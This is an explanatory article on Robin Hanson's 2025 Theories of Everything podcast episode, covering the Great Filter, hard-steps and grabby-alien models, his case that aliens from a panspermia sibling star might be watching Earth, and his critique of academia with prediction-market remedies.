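# Robin Hanson on Curt Jaimungal's Theories of Everything podcast

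## The episode, its guest and the question it starts from

Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who also writes about extraterrestrial life, forecasting and the far future. He was the guest on an episode of Theories of Everything, an interview podcast that Curt Jaimungal hosts from Toronto. The podcast's feed dates the episode 26 March 2025, and listings give its length as 100 or 102 minutes. The episode appears under three titles with the same chapter list: *Is Earth Being Monitored By Aliens?*, *The Aliens Are Watching: Robin Hanson's Controversial Theory* and *Robin Hanson: The Economic Case That Aliens Monitor Earth*.

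| Starts at | Chapters | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Introduction | under 2 minutes |
| 1:36 | The Great Filter; Where Are The Aliens?; UFOs; Panspermia; Alien Hierarchies; Alien Culture & Motivations; Probability of Aliens | about 38 minutes |
| 39:18 | Truth | about 10 minutes |
| 49:41 | Fall of Academia; Peer Review; Ranking Ideas; The System is "Broken" | about 50 minutes |

All three titles feature aliens, but the episode spends more time on academia. None of the listed chapters is about AI or brain emulations, but the show notes link to Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016), which describes a future economy of ems, human brains that have been scanned and run as software.

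### Host and guest

Jaimungal has a degree in mathematical physics from the University of Toronto. The Theories of Everything page lists theoretical physics, consciousness, AI and God as the podcast's subjects, and describes it as more technical than most podcasts, even if that means a smaller audience. *Curt Jaimungal*, a profile by the Boston broadcaster WGBH, reports 500,000 subscribers and names Noam Chomsky and Roger Penrose among past guests.

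Hanson came to economics late. According to an older CV at George Mason University, he earned a physics degree at the University of California, Irvine, in 1981 and master's degrees in physics and the philosophy of science at Chicago in 1984. He worked on machine learning at Lockheed's artificial intelligence centre until 1989 and on Bayesian statistics at NASA's Ames Research Center until 1993. He received his doctorate in social science from the California Institute of Technology in 1997. After two years at Berkeley, he joined George Mason's economics department in 1999, according to the university's faculty page, and he is an associate professor there.

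His George Mason University biography, *Robin D. Hanson*, credits him with pioneering prediction markets (markets where people bet on a question and the prices serve as probability estimates) and with coining the phrase "the Great Filter", which is the title of the episode's first chapter after the introduction.

### Fermi's question

The puzzle behind the phrase goes back to a lunch in the summer of 1950 at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. The physicist Enrico Fermi was eating with Edward Teller, Herbert York and Emil Konopinski when he suddenly asked where everybody was. The others laughed because they understood at once that he meant extraterrestrials. By the 1980s the story had become a legend with several versions, and Eric Jones, who worked at the same laboratory, wrote to the three surviving witnesses to settle it. He reproduced their replies in *Where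 Is Everybody?*.

The witnesses agreed about the question but differed on most of the rest. Konopinski remembered that on the walk to lunch the party had discussed flying saucers and a New Yorker cartoon in which little green men carried off the city's missing trash cans. (Jones used the cartoon, which ran on 20 May 1950, to date the lunch.) Teller was sure that the question had no connection with the conversation at the table. York recalled the most of Fermi's reasoning. In his account, Fermi estimated the probability of earthlike planets, of life on such planets, and of humans given life, along with the likely rise and duration of high technology, and concluded that visitors should have reached Earth long ago and many times. Fermi then suggested that they might not have come because interstellar flight was impossible or never worth the effort, or because technological civilizations died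 too soon. York told Jones to discount these last suggestions, since his memory of them was hazy.

Michael Hart turned the question into an argument in 1975. In Jones's summary, he reasoned that an advanced civilization could travel between stars and that its settlers would fill the galaxy in a few million years, a short time compared with the galaxy's age. Since the solar system contains no settlers and no sign of their engineering, Hart concluded that there are no extraterrestrials. The puzzle is usually called the "Fermi paradox", though *The Origin of the 'Fermi Paradox'* (2018) treats the question and the paradox as having separate histories, of which only the question's is fairly straightforward.

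### From dead matter to a spreading civilization

Hanson took the absence of visible alien civilizations as evidence about humanity's own prospects. "The Great Filter" is his name for whatever makes it very rare for dead matter to give rise to a civilization that spreads visibly through space. He was already using the name on a mailing list on 13 August 1996, and the final version of the essay that made it known dates from 1998.

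*The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998) begins with the claim that life spreads into whatever niches it can use. When imperial China closed itself to exploration for a time, competing peoples in Europe eventually filled the gap. Hanson expects the same in space, because a few willing colonists are enough even if most of their society would rather stay at home. He estimates a better than one in a thousand chance that, within a million years, humanity's descendants will reach the point of expanding at close to the speed of light. He also expects colonists to alter the places they settle, for instance by ringing a star with solar collectors or taking it apart. Astronomers see no such changes, and they can explain planets, stars and galaxies very well through ordinary physics, without any purposeful activity.

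So something along the path must usually fail. Hanson's best guess at the path has nine steps: a suitable star system; something that reproduces, such as RNA; simple single-celled life; complex single-celled life; sexual reproduction; many-celled life; tool-using animals with big brains; the stage where humanity is now; and an explosion of colonization. He does not claim the list is complete.

The difficulty is that specialists have a plausible explanation for nearly every step. People who base estimates on these explanations and multiply them in the Drake equation, which calculates how many civilizations should exist, often get a high number. Hanson instead starts from the observed number of spreading civilizations, which is zero, and asks how small the product must be.

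An example with invented probabilities shows the size of the gap. Hanson speaks of a billion trillion stars in our past universe, and his technical appendix uses about 10²². If one in a hundred of those 10²² stars has a suitable planet, there are 10²⁰ candidates. Each probability below is the chance that a planet passes a step, given that it has passed the earlier ones.

| Step | Chance of passing | Planets remaining |
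|---|---|---|
| Life begins | 1 in 10 | 10¹⁹ |
| Complex cells | 1 in 10 | 10¹⁸ |
| Many-celled animals | 1 in 10 | 10¹⁷ |
| Technology like ours | 1 in 100 | 10¹⁵ |
| Visible spread through space | 1 in 100 | 10¹³ |

Although none of these five chances looks generous, together they come to 1 in 10⁷, which implies ten trillion spreading civilizations. To bring the expected number down to about one, they would have to come to 1 in 10²⁰, so one or more of them must be too high, by a combined factor of 10¹³. Finding a step that is merely unlikely is therefore not enough. Hanson points out that even if life arose only once per galaxy, we would still have to explain why nobody has arrived from any of the other galaxies.

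### Why Earth's own history cannot settle it

The fact that Earth passed the early steps doesn't show they were easy, because only planets that passed them have observers. Hanson adds a mathematical result about hard steps, which are stages so unlikely that each would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable.

He illustrates it with locks. Someone has one hour to open five of them, in order, by trial and error. On average the locks would take 36 seconds, 6 minutes, 1 hour, 10 hours and 100 hours. Nearly every attempt fails. In the few that succeed, the two easy locks take about 35 seconds and four and a half minutes, close to their usual averages, and the one-hour lock takes 12 minutes. The ten-hour and hundred-hour locks take about 14 minutes each, and roughly 14 minutes remain at the end.

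This is because when a step has a small constant chance *f* per unit of time, its chance of happening within a short period *t* is about *f* × *t*. For a series of hard steps, the probability density of any particular set of durations is therefore about the product of all the *f*s, whatever the durations are. Making one step ten times harder makes success ten times rarer but doesn't change the pattern of durations among the successes. So nobody can infer how hard such a step was from the time it took on Earth. A step that Earth completed in 300 million years might have an expected time of 30 billion years, or 30 trillion.

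The fossil record can give a rough count of the hard steps, because they should be spaced more or less evenly. Hanson estimated seven to nine, typically about 0.3 billion years apart. He also acknowledged complications. For example, the earliest known large complex cells appear at about the time oxygen came to dominate the atmosphere, so the fossils may mark a change in the environment rather than the evolutionary breakthrough, which may have happened earlier.

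With this count he could explain the whole filter without a near-miracle at any one point. A step with an expected time of thirty billion years has about a one per cent chance of happening in any given 0.3 billion years. If there are nine such steps, one star in a hundred is suitable, and a civilization at our stage has one chance in a hundred of neither destroying itself soon nor permanently banning colonization, the eleven chances multiply to 10⁻²², or about one success among all the stars in view. These figures are illustrative. Hanson later quantified the filter differently, with a model of grabby civilizations, which expand fast, visibly change the space they hold and stop others from arising there.

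### Behind us or ahead

Humanity's prospects depend on where the filter lies, even though its total size is the same in every case. If the missing factor of 10¹³ in the example belongs entirely to the origin of life, only about a hundred planets in the visible universe ever reach our stage, and each has the one in a hundred chance of spreading shown in the table. If the factor belongs entirely to the last step, 10¹⁵ planets reach our stage, about ten thousand in every galaxy of a hundred billion stars, and each has one chance in 10¹⁵ of spreading.

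Hanson drew this conclusion in September 1996, in reply to a mailing-list post suggesting that the filter lay ahead and might involve ruthless AI or self-replicating "grey goo". If so, he wrote, humanity had only a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of starting a wave of colonization, and people "should become obsessively focused on finding and avoiding disaster scenarios." That figure applies to the extreme case in which practically none of the filter is behind us.

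The same reasoning implies that finding alien life, which people usually hope for, could be bad news. Any discovery that makes the past steps look easier suggests that more of the filter lies ahead of us, so continuing to find no sign of aliens is mildly good news. Hanson used a recent example from 1996, when a team led by David McKay reported possible traces of ancient life in a Martian meteorite. If life had begun on Mars independently of Earth, the step from dead matter to single cells would have to be fairly easy, and hope for our future would depend on some other past step being hard. If rocks had carried life from one planet to the other, we would have learned little from the find. A radio signal from another civilization would be worse news than microbes, because its senders would have passed nearly every step that we have.

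The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the argument to a wider readership in Technology Review in 2008. Centauri Dreams' *The 'Great Filter' Tackles Fermi* (2008) recounts his emphasis on how severe a future filter would have to be. The fall of Rome would not qualify, because Europe recovered in about a thousand years, a short time for a civilization that might last for millions. The disaster would have to end a civilization's chances permanently, and it would have to strike almost every civilization.

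Hanson doubted that most of the filter lay ahead. He thought it possible, though unlikely, that only one world in a million at our stage avoids nuclear war or ecological ruin, and noted that even this would leave most of the filter unexplained. He guessed that most of it lies in the evolution of life and intelligence, the steps he thought people understood least. A one in a million chance of survival would still be reason for alarm, so his advice to study the question and guard against catastrophe does not depend on that guess.

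### Ways out of the argument

The weakest claim is that a successful civilization would be visible. Carl Sagan and William Newman had suggested that civilizations either destroy themselves or lose interest in territory. Hanson objected that such explanations have to hold almost without exception, because the sky would still be full of civilizations if a tenth of them, or even a millionth, kept expanding. He saw no reason in social science to expect such uniformity. Competition favours whoever expands, and stopping it would take global control over reproduction, which he thought implied at least a strong world government.

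Physics might also explain why we see no aliens. Travel between the stars may be harder than it looks, large-scale engineering may be impossible, or advanced structures may happen to look natural. Hanson also considered a "common zoo", in which aliens have set aside nearly all the matter we can see as a nature preserve. They would have to agree on this across the whole visible universe and punish anyone who sent out a radio signal or a probe. He included the idea mainly to show how much a purely social explanation has to assume.

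Like Hanson's 1998 position, the theory in the 2025 Theories of Everything show notes involves aliens who stay out of sight, but it requires much less coordination. The aliens watching us belong to a single civilization, perhaps a million years ahead of ours, that may share an ancient past with humanity. Hanson explains that shared past by panspermia, the spread of life from one planet or star system to another.

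## Why Hanson thinks aliens might be watching Earth

Hanson's argument that aliens might be nearby starts from a model in which almost all aliens are very far away. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) describes a universe in which grabby civilizations appear at random places, expand in every direction at the same speed and stop only where they meet each other. S. Jay Olson had been publishing similar models since 2015. Hanson's group added a rule, from the theory of hard steps, for how the chance of a new civilization appearing grows over time.

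| Parameter | Evidence behind the estimate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Power *n*, which sets how steeply the chance rises | Gaps between events in Earth's history | About 6, plausibly 3 to 12 |
| Timescale, which sets how common grabby civilizations are | Today's date, treated as a typical starting date | About one per million galaxies |
| Speed of expansion | The absence of alien territory in our sky | Over half the speed of light |

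### The power law and our early date

Suppose a planet must pass *n* hard steps, each with a small constant chance *f* per unit of time. As with the locks, every way of fitting the steps into the available time is about equally likely. Adding up all these ways, the chance of finishing by time *t* is about (*f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₙ) × *t*ⁿ / *n*!, as long as that chance is small. It grows as *t*ⁿ. With six hard steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64, and a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance.

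Researchers have used the same model for cancer since 1953. A cell usually needs six or seven mutations to become cancerous, and each would on average take far longer than a lifetime. About 40 per cent of people develop cancer anyway, because a body has some 30 trillion cells in which this sequence of mutations could happen.

Hanson and his colleagues estimate the number of hard steps on Earth from two gaps. Life appeared roughly 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, and complex life has about 1.1 billion years left. If *e* hard steps divide a habitable period of 5.4 billion years evenly, each gap should last 5.4/(*e* + 1) billion years. The shorter gap gives 12.5 steps and the longer one gives 3.9. The researchers choose a power of six as a cautious middle value.

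This makes humanity's arrival look oddly early. About 95 per cent of stars last longer than the Sun, some of them about two thousand times longer, so the power law strongly favours late arrivals around long-lived stars. If some planets stay habitable for more than a trillion years, today falls within the earliest 1 per cent of arrival dates for any power above 1.5. Even if no planet stays habitable beyond 10 billion years, a power of six puts us in the earliest 11 per cent.

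In 2021 Hanson and his coauthors knew of no published criticism of the idea that Earth had passed some hard steps. Daniel Mills and colleagues published one in Science Advances in 2025, arguing that there may have been no hard steps and that slow changes in the environment, such as the rise of oxygen, set the pace of evolution. On this view humans appeared soon after Earth became suitable for them. Hanson's model already allows for such delays, which shorten the time available for hard steps and lower the estimated number of steps but leave the power law in place for any that remain. If none remain, the power law gives no reason to find the date of our appearance strange. According to the 2021 paper, the puzzle goes away if there were fewer than two hard steps and planets stay habitable only briefly.

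### A deadline, and an objection to it

The calculation above assumes that the universe stays empty long enough for civilizations to arise on late planets. Grabby civilizations would fill it before then, so the late civilizations that made us look early would never arise. Compared only with civilizations that arise before the universe fills, we are not unusually early.

Another explanation is that planets around small, long-lived stars can't support advanced life, for instance because of stellar flares or because one side of the planet always faces the star. Hanson and colleagues reply that this assumes life must follow a path close to Earth's. Most of these problems wouldn't matter much on an ocean world.

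*The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox* (Barta, 2023) applies the same reasoning to the aliens. Hanson finds it suspicious that we don't live around a long-lived red star, given how many observers such stars should have, and his model explains why we don't. But if grabby civilizations will fill most of space, their members should vastly outnumber people like us, and it is just as suspicious that we aren't among them.

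The 2021 paper offers a partial answer, because it treats our date as a sample from the *starting dates* of grabby civilizations. Colonists born later in alien territory don't belong to that group. Barta finds this restriction arbitrary, because someone could narrow the group further, to observers who arise around yellow stars, and Earth would be typical without any aliens. Barta also considers the possibility that grabby civilizations consist of machines with few or no conscious observers, and finds this unappealing too. Restricting the group to starting dates does suit a model that predicts when civilizations start and makes no claim about their populations. Still, the case for a deadline depends on that comparison group, and the paper does little to defend it.

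### How fast, how far and how soon

We can also use our date to estimate how common grabby civilizations are, even if humanity never becomes one. Hanson and colleagues compare this to standing on a strange planet and judging from how things bounce that you could jump 1.3 metres, which tells you about the planet's gravity whether or not you jump.

The speed estimate comes from the fact that we see no alien civilizations. Alien territory close enough to see would usually look much larger than the full moon. If we ignore the expansion of space, a civilization that started a billion light years away and spread at a tenth of the speed of light would be visible from Earth for nine billion years before it arrived. At nine tenths of the speed of light, it would be visible for only about 110 million years. An empty sky is therefore much less surprising if aliens expand fast, and the model strongly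 disfavours speeds below about a third of the speed of light.

From these estimates the authors conclude that:

- grabby civilizations now hold 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume
- each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies
- our descendants, if they expand, could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

The speed estimate fails if alien territory looks almost natural. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could spread without the galaxy-scale energy use that astronomers look for. The 2021 paper allows for something similar. If alien territory looks only subtly different from natural space, aliens might expand more slowly, and astronomers could search for faint circular borders in the sky.

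With a power of six, there must be more than ten thousand quiet civilizations for each grabby one before we should expect even one quiet civilization to have ever existed in our galaxy. To expect one active there now, the ratio must exceed ten million, assuming that each lasts a million years. But if quiet civilizations so rarely become grabby, humanity's chance is equally small. Respondents to one author's Twitter poll were far more hopeful, with a median estimate of about one chance in 2.5.

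### A neighbour from the same nursery

Alien visits to Earth therefore need a special explanation, which Hanson gives in *UFOs*, an essay on his blog Overcoming Bias. He presents it only as a story that "isn't crazy". It has to explain why aliens are here when the rest of the universe looks dead, and why they would let people glimpse them but never talk to anyone.

Hanson starts with panspermia. In his scenario, life arises on a planet he calls Eden and evolves for billions of years. An impact then knocks loose a rock that carries life to the gas cloud where the Sun is forming. Thousands of young stars lie close together there, and the many rocks flying between them soon spread life to them all. The stars later drift apart. This would allow advanced life to be extremely rare in the universe and still occur twice in one galaxy.

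Hanson acknowledges that this works only if life passed most of the Great Filter on Eden. Otherwise each sibling planet would have to repeat Earth's luck. If, for example, Earth passed six hard steps, each with an expected time ten times the habitable period, the formula above gives any similar planet a chance of about 1 in 700 million of passing all six. A second success among a few thousand stars would then be very unlikely. Hanson could place most of the six steps on Eden, and he and his co-authors suggest that the complexity of the earliest known life points to hard steps before Earth. But then the gaps in Earth's history would no longer support the count of six.

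If a panspermia sibling exists, it is probably either far ahead of us or far behind, since two planets are unlikely to reach the same stage at the same time after billions of years of evolution. In a later post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson guesses that our sibling reached humanity's present level over a hundred million years ago. He adds that its members may now be entirely artificial, in which case there would be no real difference between the aliens and their probes.

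Such a civilization could have colonized the galaxy long ago. Since nobody has, Hanson infers that it forbids expansion, probably through a strong central government. The rule might protect nature or the rulers' own position. In another Overcoming Bias post, he writes that independent colonies could challenge a home government's status and escape its laws, and that the government might also ban advanced AI or brain emulations.

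Hanson concedes that this is "something of a conspiracy theory", though a smaller one than the usual zoo hypothesis. It still conflicts with his 1998 argument that a few willing colonists are enough to fill a galaxy. If that argument is right, the alien government must have stopped every such group for perhaps a hundred million years.

The rule also gives the aliens a reason to come here. They would know which stars were born with theirs, and humanity's descendants might start colonizing the galaxy in much less than a million years. Destroying or conquering us would be the surest way to prevent that. Since they have done neither, Hanson infers that they want us to accept the rule voluntarily.

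### Impressing us without talking

Hanson suggests that aliens might use status to persuade us. Most social species have a hierarchy in which lower-ranking animals defer to higher-ranking ones and copy them. He argues that humans domesticated other species by getting them to see us as the top of their hierarchy. Aliens could do the same to us by staying nearby for a long time, looking peaceful and showing abilities far beyond ours. People would come to admire them, work out that they don't colonize, and follow their example. Hanson expects that aliens would also have a harsher plan in case this one failed.

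Talking with humans would put this at risk. People would ask about the visitors' habits, history and plans, and would hate some of the answers, since people take offence even at human cultures slightly different from their own. Refusing to answer would only show which answers were bad news. A distant government might also distrust its own envoys, who could come to sympathize with humans. It could approve a plan of brief, silent displays in advance and leave it unchanged.

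Readers criticized this part most. One reader of Overcoming Bias pointed out that aliens who wanted to impress us could park a mothership over New York, and thought UFOs look blurry because a clear view would show something ordinary. Another suggested that aliens could put a sign on Mars asking us never to leave the solar system.

Hanson's general reply, in a June 2021 post on Overcoming Bias, is that human societies also do things that seem self-defeating, such as fighting wars, so we shouldn't expect to predict aliens. He gives at least a 10 per cent chance that aliens waiting here would be evasive without hiding completely. A reader answered that if we don't know the aliens' goals, any specific behaviour should be very unlikely. Ten per cent is reasonable for the whole range of behaviour between complete secrecy and open contact, but it would be far too high for the particular plan of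 winning our deference through status.

*The extraterrestrial hypothesis* (Lane, 2025) also argues that critics have not considered all the motives aliens might have for hiding from us. But Lane thinks complex life probably isn't rare in our galaxy, whereas Hanson's argument requires it to be rare everywhere except among the Sun's siblings.

### Putting a number on it

The June 2021 post breaks the story into four events and gives each a minimum probability, assuming that the earlier ones have happened.

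| Event | What would make it likely | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Panspermia seeded Earth in the Sun's nursery | Many rocks moving between young stars | 10% |
| A sibling star produced a long-lived advanced civilization long ago | Most of the Great Filter lying on Eden | 10% |
| That civilization bans expansion and came here to enforce the ban | A strong world government | 10% |
| It causes or allows UFO-style encounters | Alien behaviour being hard to predict | 10% |

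Multiplying them gives 1 in 10,000. This is Hanson's *prior*, the probability he assigns before looking at any UFO report, and he regards it as a lower bound. On Overcoming Bias in 2026, he put it between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000.

Because the estimate multiplies probabilities together, one bad guess can make the result badly wrong. In the illustration with six hard steps on Earth, the chance of a second civilization among five thousand sibling stars is about 7 in a million. If that figure replaces the second 10 per cent in the estimate, the total falls below 1 in 100 million.

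Hanson argues that his prior for alien visits is high enough that ordinary evidence could overcome it. About one death in a thousand is a murder, and a victim might have a thousand associates, so the prior that a particular person committed a given murder is roughly one in a million. Juries still convict, often without conclusive proof. A reader of Overcoming Bias objected that everyone already knows murders happen, while nobody has established that any alien visit has. Trials also often have physical evidence, such as marks on a bullet, that would be very unlikely if the accused were innocent.

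Bayes' rule can be used to work out how much evidence Hanson would need. It multiplies the prior odds by how many times more likely the evidence is if aliens are here than if they are not. For example, a prior of 1 in 10,000 (an illustrative figure, not Hanson's) means odds of 1 to 9,999.

- Evidence 1,000 times more likely with aliens gives odds of 1,000 to 9,999, a probability of about 9 per cent.
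- Evidence 100,000 times more likely gives odds of about 10 to 1, or 91 per cent.
- With a prior of 1 in 100 million, that same stronger evidence gives only about 0.1 per cent.

In 2021 Hanson backed his view with a bet against his close friend, the economist Bryan Caplan, who was "virtually sure" that aliens are not visiting. Under the terms Caplan published on Econlib, Hanson paid him $10 in advance. If Caplan ever becomes convinced that aliens have visited Earth during their lifetimes, he owes Hanson $10,000, rising by 5 per cent a year to about $12,800 in 2026. Caplan would accept as proof seeing aliens or unmistakably non-human technology himself, or long, high-quality video confirmed by several prestigious news outlets. The bet ends if either of them dies.

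If the yearly increase makes up for the wait, Hanson breaks even if his chance of winning is one in a thousand. But he wins only if Caplan changes his mind, and aliens who avoid leaving clear evidence might never give Caplan a reason to. Caplan wrote at the time that Hanson doubted aliens were visiting, so the bet didn't mean Hanson thought visits were likely.

### The quality of the evidence

The argument then depends on the sighting reports. Of more than 100,000 since 1940, Hanson considers about 5 per cent strong, for example because they have reliable witnesses or physical evidence. He guesses that at least a thousand of these also involve amazing abilities. In *UFOs Show Govt. Competence As Either Surprisingly High Or Low*, he concludes that hoaxes and aliens are more likely explanations than honest error or secret government technology, and that a centrally organized hoax is more likely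 than scattered ones. The idea of official deception has some support, since the Wall Street Journal reported in *The Pentagon Disinformation That Fueled America’s UFO Mythology* that the Pentagon had sometimes spread false UFO stories.

The philosopher David Thorstad mainly criticizes Hanson for quickly dismissing error as an explanation. Thorstad (2023), in *Epistemics*, notes that error is the usual explanation for reports of witches, ghosts and Bigfoot, and that Hanson rejects it for the strong cases with little more than advice to "pay more attention". Vinding (2023) adds that Hanson supports his claim about the strongest reports with only two sources, James Fox's documentary *The Phenomenon* and a book by Leslie Kean.

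In a 2026 post, Hanson replies that the dozen best UFO cases meet the standards of testimony that people use outside academia. He finds them much better than the best field reports of ball lightning, which scientists generally accept. But picking the best dozen can make honest mistakes look like strong evidence. If such mistakes produced a baffling report only once in a thousand sightings, 100,000 sightings would still contain about a hundred. A fair test must also count the explained cases and the times people looked up and saw nothing strange.

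Since 2025 Hanson has also relied on evidence from telescopes, which he calls the strongest so far that some UFOs are aliens (*Pre-Sputnik Earth-Orbit Glints*, 2025). Beatriz Villarroel and colleagues found brief points of light on photographic plates taken at the Palomar Observatory in California before the first satellite went up in 1957. One plate from April 1950 shows nine in a small patch of sky. Hanson thinks they are sunlight flashing off large flat objects in orbit. These points of light were 45 per cent more likely to appear within a day of a nuclear test, and nights with more of them also tended to have more UFO reports.

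Astronomers disagree about whether the lights were in the sky at all. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, cites an analysis that attributes some of them to flaws in the photographic emulsion. It also describes a finding that significantly fewer flashes appear where Earth's shadow would block sunlight, which flaws in a plate would not explain. *Independent Replication of Nuclear Test-Transient Correlations and Earth Shadow Deficit* (2026) reports the same pattern, though from the same set of plates.

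A critique by Watters and colleagues attributes the link with nuclear tests to the test dates happening to fall on nights when the telescope was in use. *A Response to paper Critical Evaluation of Studies Alleging Evidence for Technosignatures* (2026) replies that this might affect whether any flashes appear on a given date, but doesn't explain why their *number* is higher around tests. It also reports a correlation of 0.13 between flashes and UFO reports, which is weak even if it is real. In August 2026, *Microscopy assessment of two multiple-transient candidates* still found it unclear whether individual points were real flashes or plate defects. Even proof that the flashes were real would not show what caused them.

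Hanson thinks concern for status keeps academics from weighing evidence for alien visitors fairly. He argues that many intellectuals have ridiculed the idea for decades and would lose standing if it proved true. That might be a reason to give their rejection less weight, but it isn't evidence for aliens.

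## What Hanson thinks is wrong with academia, and his remedies

Hanson's complaint about how academics treat UFO reports is part of a broader criticism he was already making while he worked at NASA. Hanson (1990) argued in *Could Gambling Save Science* that academics earn publications, grants and tenure by telling a story that other insiders like today, whether or not their ideas later prove correct. A scholar who fails to get tenure gains little from being proved right twenty years later.

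### What academia's customers pay for

In *More Academic Prestige Futures* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson lists three functions of academia: conferring prestige, preserving and teaching knowledge, and adding to knowledge. He thinks those who pay for academia care more about prestige than about adding to knowledge, which most people regard as the most important function. In his view, governments, companies and philanthropists fund research largely to associate themselves with impressive people, and students and journalists want the same thing.

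Universities and journals can offer that association only while others think highly of them. Scholars therefore get their standing from the journals, employers and funders that have accepted them, and those institutions get theirs from the scholars they accept. According to Hanson, academics spend a lot of time gossiping until they agree on these rankings, and much less time considering whether anyone deserves their place.

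Peer review favors work that established scholars like. Authors do well if they praise insiders, follow fashion and avoid subjects that fall between fields. Counting publications encourages them to split their work into the smallest publishable pieces. Hanson asks readers to imagine companies choosing products the same way. Makers of similar products would judge each proposal anonymously and without risk, and the proposals they liked would win even if the products turned out to be useless.

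This would explain why academia has done little about reforms it has known of for decades. Hanson also notes in *Intellectual Prestige Futures*, a post on Overcoming Bias, that few journals showed interest in market forecasts of whether repeating a submitted study would produce the same result. But editors might have doubted the forecasts or disliked the extra work, so this is weak evidence about what they value.

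### How grants replaced prizes

Prizes were a common way to pay for research in the eighteenth century. Historians of science have mostly held that grants replaced them because grants work better. In *Patterns of Patronage*, Hanson (1998) proposed instead that the kinds of funder who prefer grants had become more common.

Hanson used James McClellan's survey of 135 eighteenth-century scientific societies to distinguish payment for results, such as prizes and medals, from payment for effort, such as salaries and expeditions. Thirty-two societies paid only for results, 15 paid for both, and five paid only for effort. All five that paid only for effort had support from a government above city level.

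Hanson then fitted a statistical model and applied it to an imaginary society resembling modern research funding. The society is wholly devoted to science and has one patron, a non-local government with no single ruler. If such a society pays for effort or results at all, the model gives an 83 per cent chance that it pays only for effort. With a private patron, the chance is 4.5 per cent.

The 83 per cent figure depends heavily on the type of government. For a monarchy, the same model gives about 22 per cent, and most of the remaining probability is that the society pays for both grants and prizes. Hanson estimated the effect behind this difference from nine cases, and it was not statistically significant at the usual level. His data therefore support the claim that governments favoured grants more strongly than they support the claim that modern governments would abandon prizes.

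He suspects the leaders of scientific societies pushed for grants because grants gave them more control over the money. In 1831 the founder of the British Association for the Advancement of Science announced prize competitions. The association's leaders set up grants instead, and most of the money went repeatedly to the same ten insiders. In Paris, Baron Montyon's will of 1820 endowed two very large annual prizes, one for making industry less unhealthy and one for improving medicine. The Academy of Sciences got royal permission to depart from the will. It spent some of the money on its journal and some on grants, which it still called prizes to avoid legal challenges.

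These cases show insiders benefiting from grants, but not that prizes would have produced more science. Grants let researchers buy equipment before they have results, and *Scientific Grant Funding* (2022) concludes that they are probably the most effective way to support early-stage research. Hanson himself says his history offers no direct argument for prizes. It only weakens the objection that funders have already tried prizes.

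### Betting on scientific questions

In 1990 Hanson proposed "idea futures", which would pay for information about a question, whereas an ordinary prize requires someone to decide in advance which achievement to reward. A bank takes $10 and issues two coupons, one worth $10 if a claim proves true and the other worth $10 if it proves false. If the first coupon trades at $3.20, the price implies a 32 per cent chance that the claim is true. Judges settle the claim later, ideally once the answer is obvious. Hanson measures progress by how fast scientific opinion approaches the view that long study would eventually produce, and leaves aside whether that view is ultimately true.

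One of his examples is Alfred Wegener, who published his theory of continental drift in 1915 and died an outcast in 1930, three decades before geologists began to take it seriously. Wegener could have offered to bet on his theory at odds of one to four, which implies at least a 20 per cent chance that he was right. Critics who called the theory impossible would have had to accept that figure or put up money to lower it.

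In another example of how bets could pay for research, a foundation spends millions subsidizing a market on the mass of the neutrino, and a laboratory spends $300,000 measuring it. The market gives a 4 per cent chance that the mass exceeds a certain value, while the laboratory's result puts the chance at 0.1 per cent at most. The laboratory quietly bets against a high mass, publishes, starts selling when the market's estimate has fallen to 0.7 per cent, and makes $400,000. But at those prices each dollar staked earns only two or three cents, so the laboratory would need to stake more than ten million dollars to make that much.

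Simply Statistics' *Prediction Markets for Science* (2015) objects that only experiments provide real information about a hypothesis, and that most traders can contribute only opinions because they will not have done an experiment. The neutrino example answers this in principle, because the profits pay for an experiment, but it is less clear that this is a cheap way to fund experiments. In *Reply to Comments on Could Gambling Save Science?*, Hanson (1995) called it an open question whether better incentives would outweigh the burden of wording questions, judging them and following prices.

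### Prices without a crowd

Few people would want to trade on the mass of the neutrino, and a bet normally needs someone on the other side. Hanson would solve this by having the sponsor fund an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade at a price set by how many shares it has sold. A researcher with new information can then profit even if nobody else trades.

His logarithmic market scoring rule sets the prices with a cost function:

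*C* = *b* × ln(e^(*q*₁/*b*) + e^(*q*₂/*b*) + … + e^(*q*ₙ/*b*))

Here *q*₁ is the number of shares sold on the first outcome, and so on. Each share pays 1 if its outcome happens. The sponsor chooses *b*. A trader pays the amount by which the purchase raises *C*. The current price of an outcome is its term in the brackets divided by the sum of all the terms, so the prices add up to 1.

With two outcomes and *b* = 100:

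- Before any trades, *C* is 100 × ln 2, or 69.3, and each outcome has a price of 0.50.
- Someone buys 50 shares of the first outcome. *C* rises to 97.4, so they pay 28.1, and the price rises to about 0.62.
- If that outcome happens they receive 50 and make 21.9. Otherwise they lose the 28.1.

Traders who care only about expected profit do best to keep buying until the price matches their own estimate. The sponsor can lose at most 69.3, however much people trade. For instance, a buyer of 1,000 shares in the winning outcome would pay about 930.7 and receive 1,000. A larger *b* rewards information more generously but raises the sponsor's maximum loss, which is 6,931 when *b* = 10,000.

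Hanson argues in *Fixing Academia Via Prediction Markets* on Overcoming Bias that funders should subsidize the market maker, not the betting pot. Anyone who bets can collect a share of money added to the pot, even if they have learned nothing about the question.

A small subsidy also makes the price cheap to distort. With *b* = 100, pushing the price from 0.50 to 0.90 costs 160.9. If the true chance is one half, the manipulator loses about 51 on average, which a scholar or a company might consider a bargain. Hanson replies that informed traders can profit by pushing the price back. That works when many people follow the question, but if it is obscure, there may be nobody watching who knows better.

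### Leaving the verdict to historians

Hanson worries that markets on scientific questions produce intellectual progress when their customers mainly want prestige. *Intellectual Prestige Futures* therefore proposes ranking scholars for those customers. Historians a century or two from now would judge how much each scholar's work had helped people discover the truth, and traders today would bet on those judgments. Universities and funders could use the prices to decide whom to hire or support.

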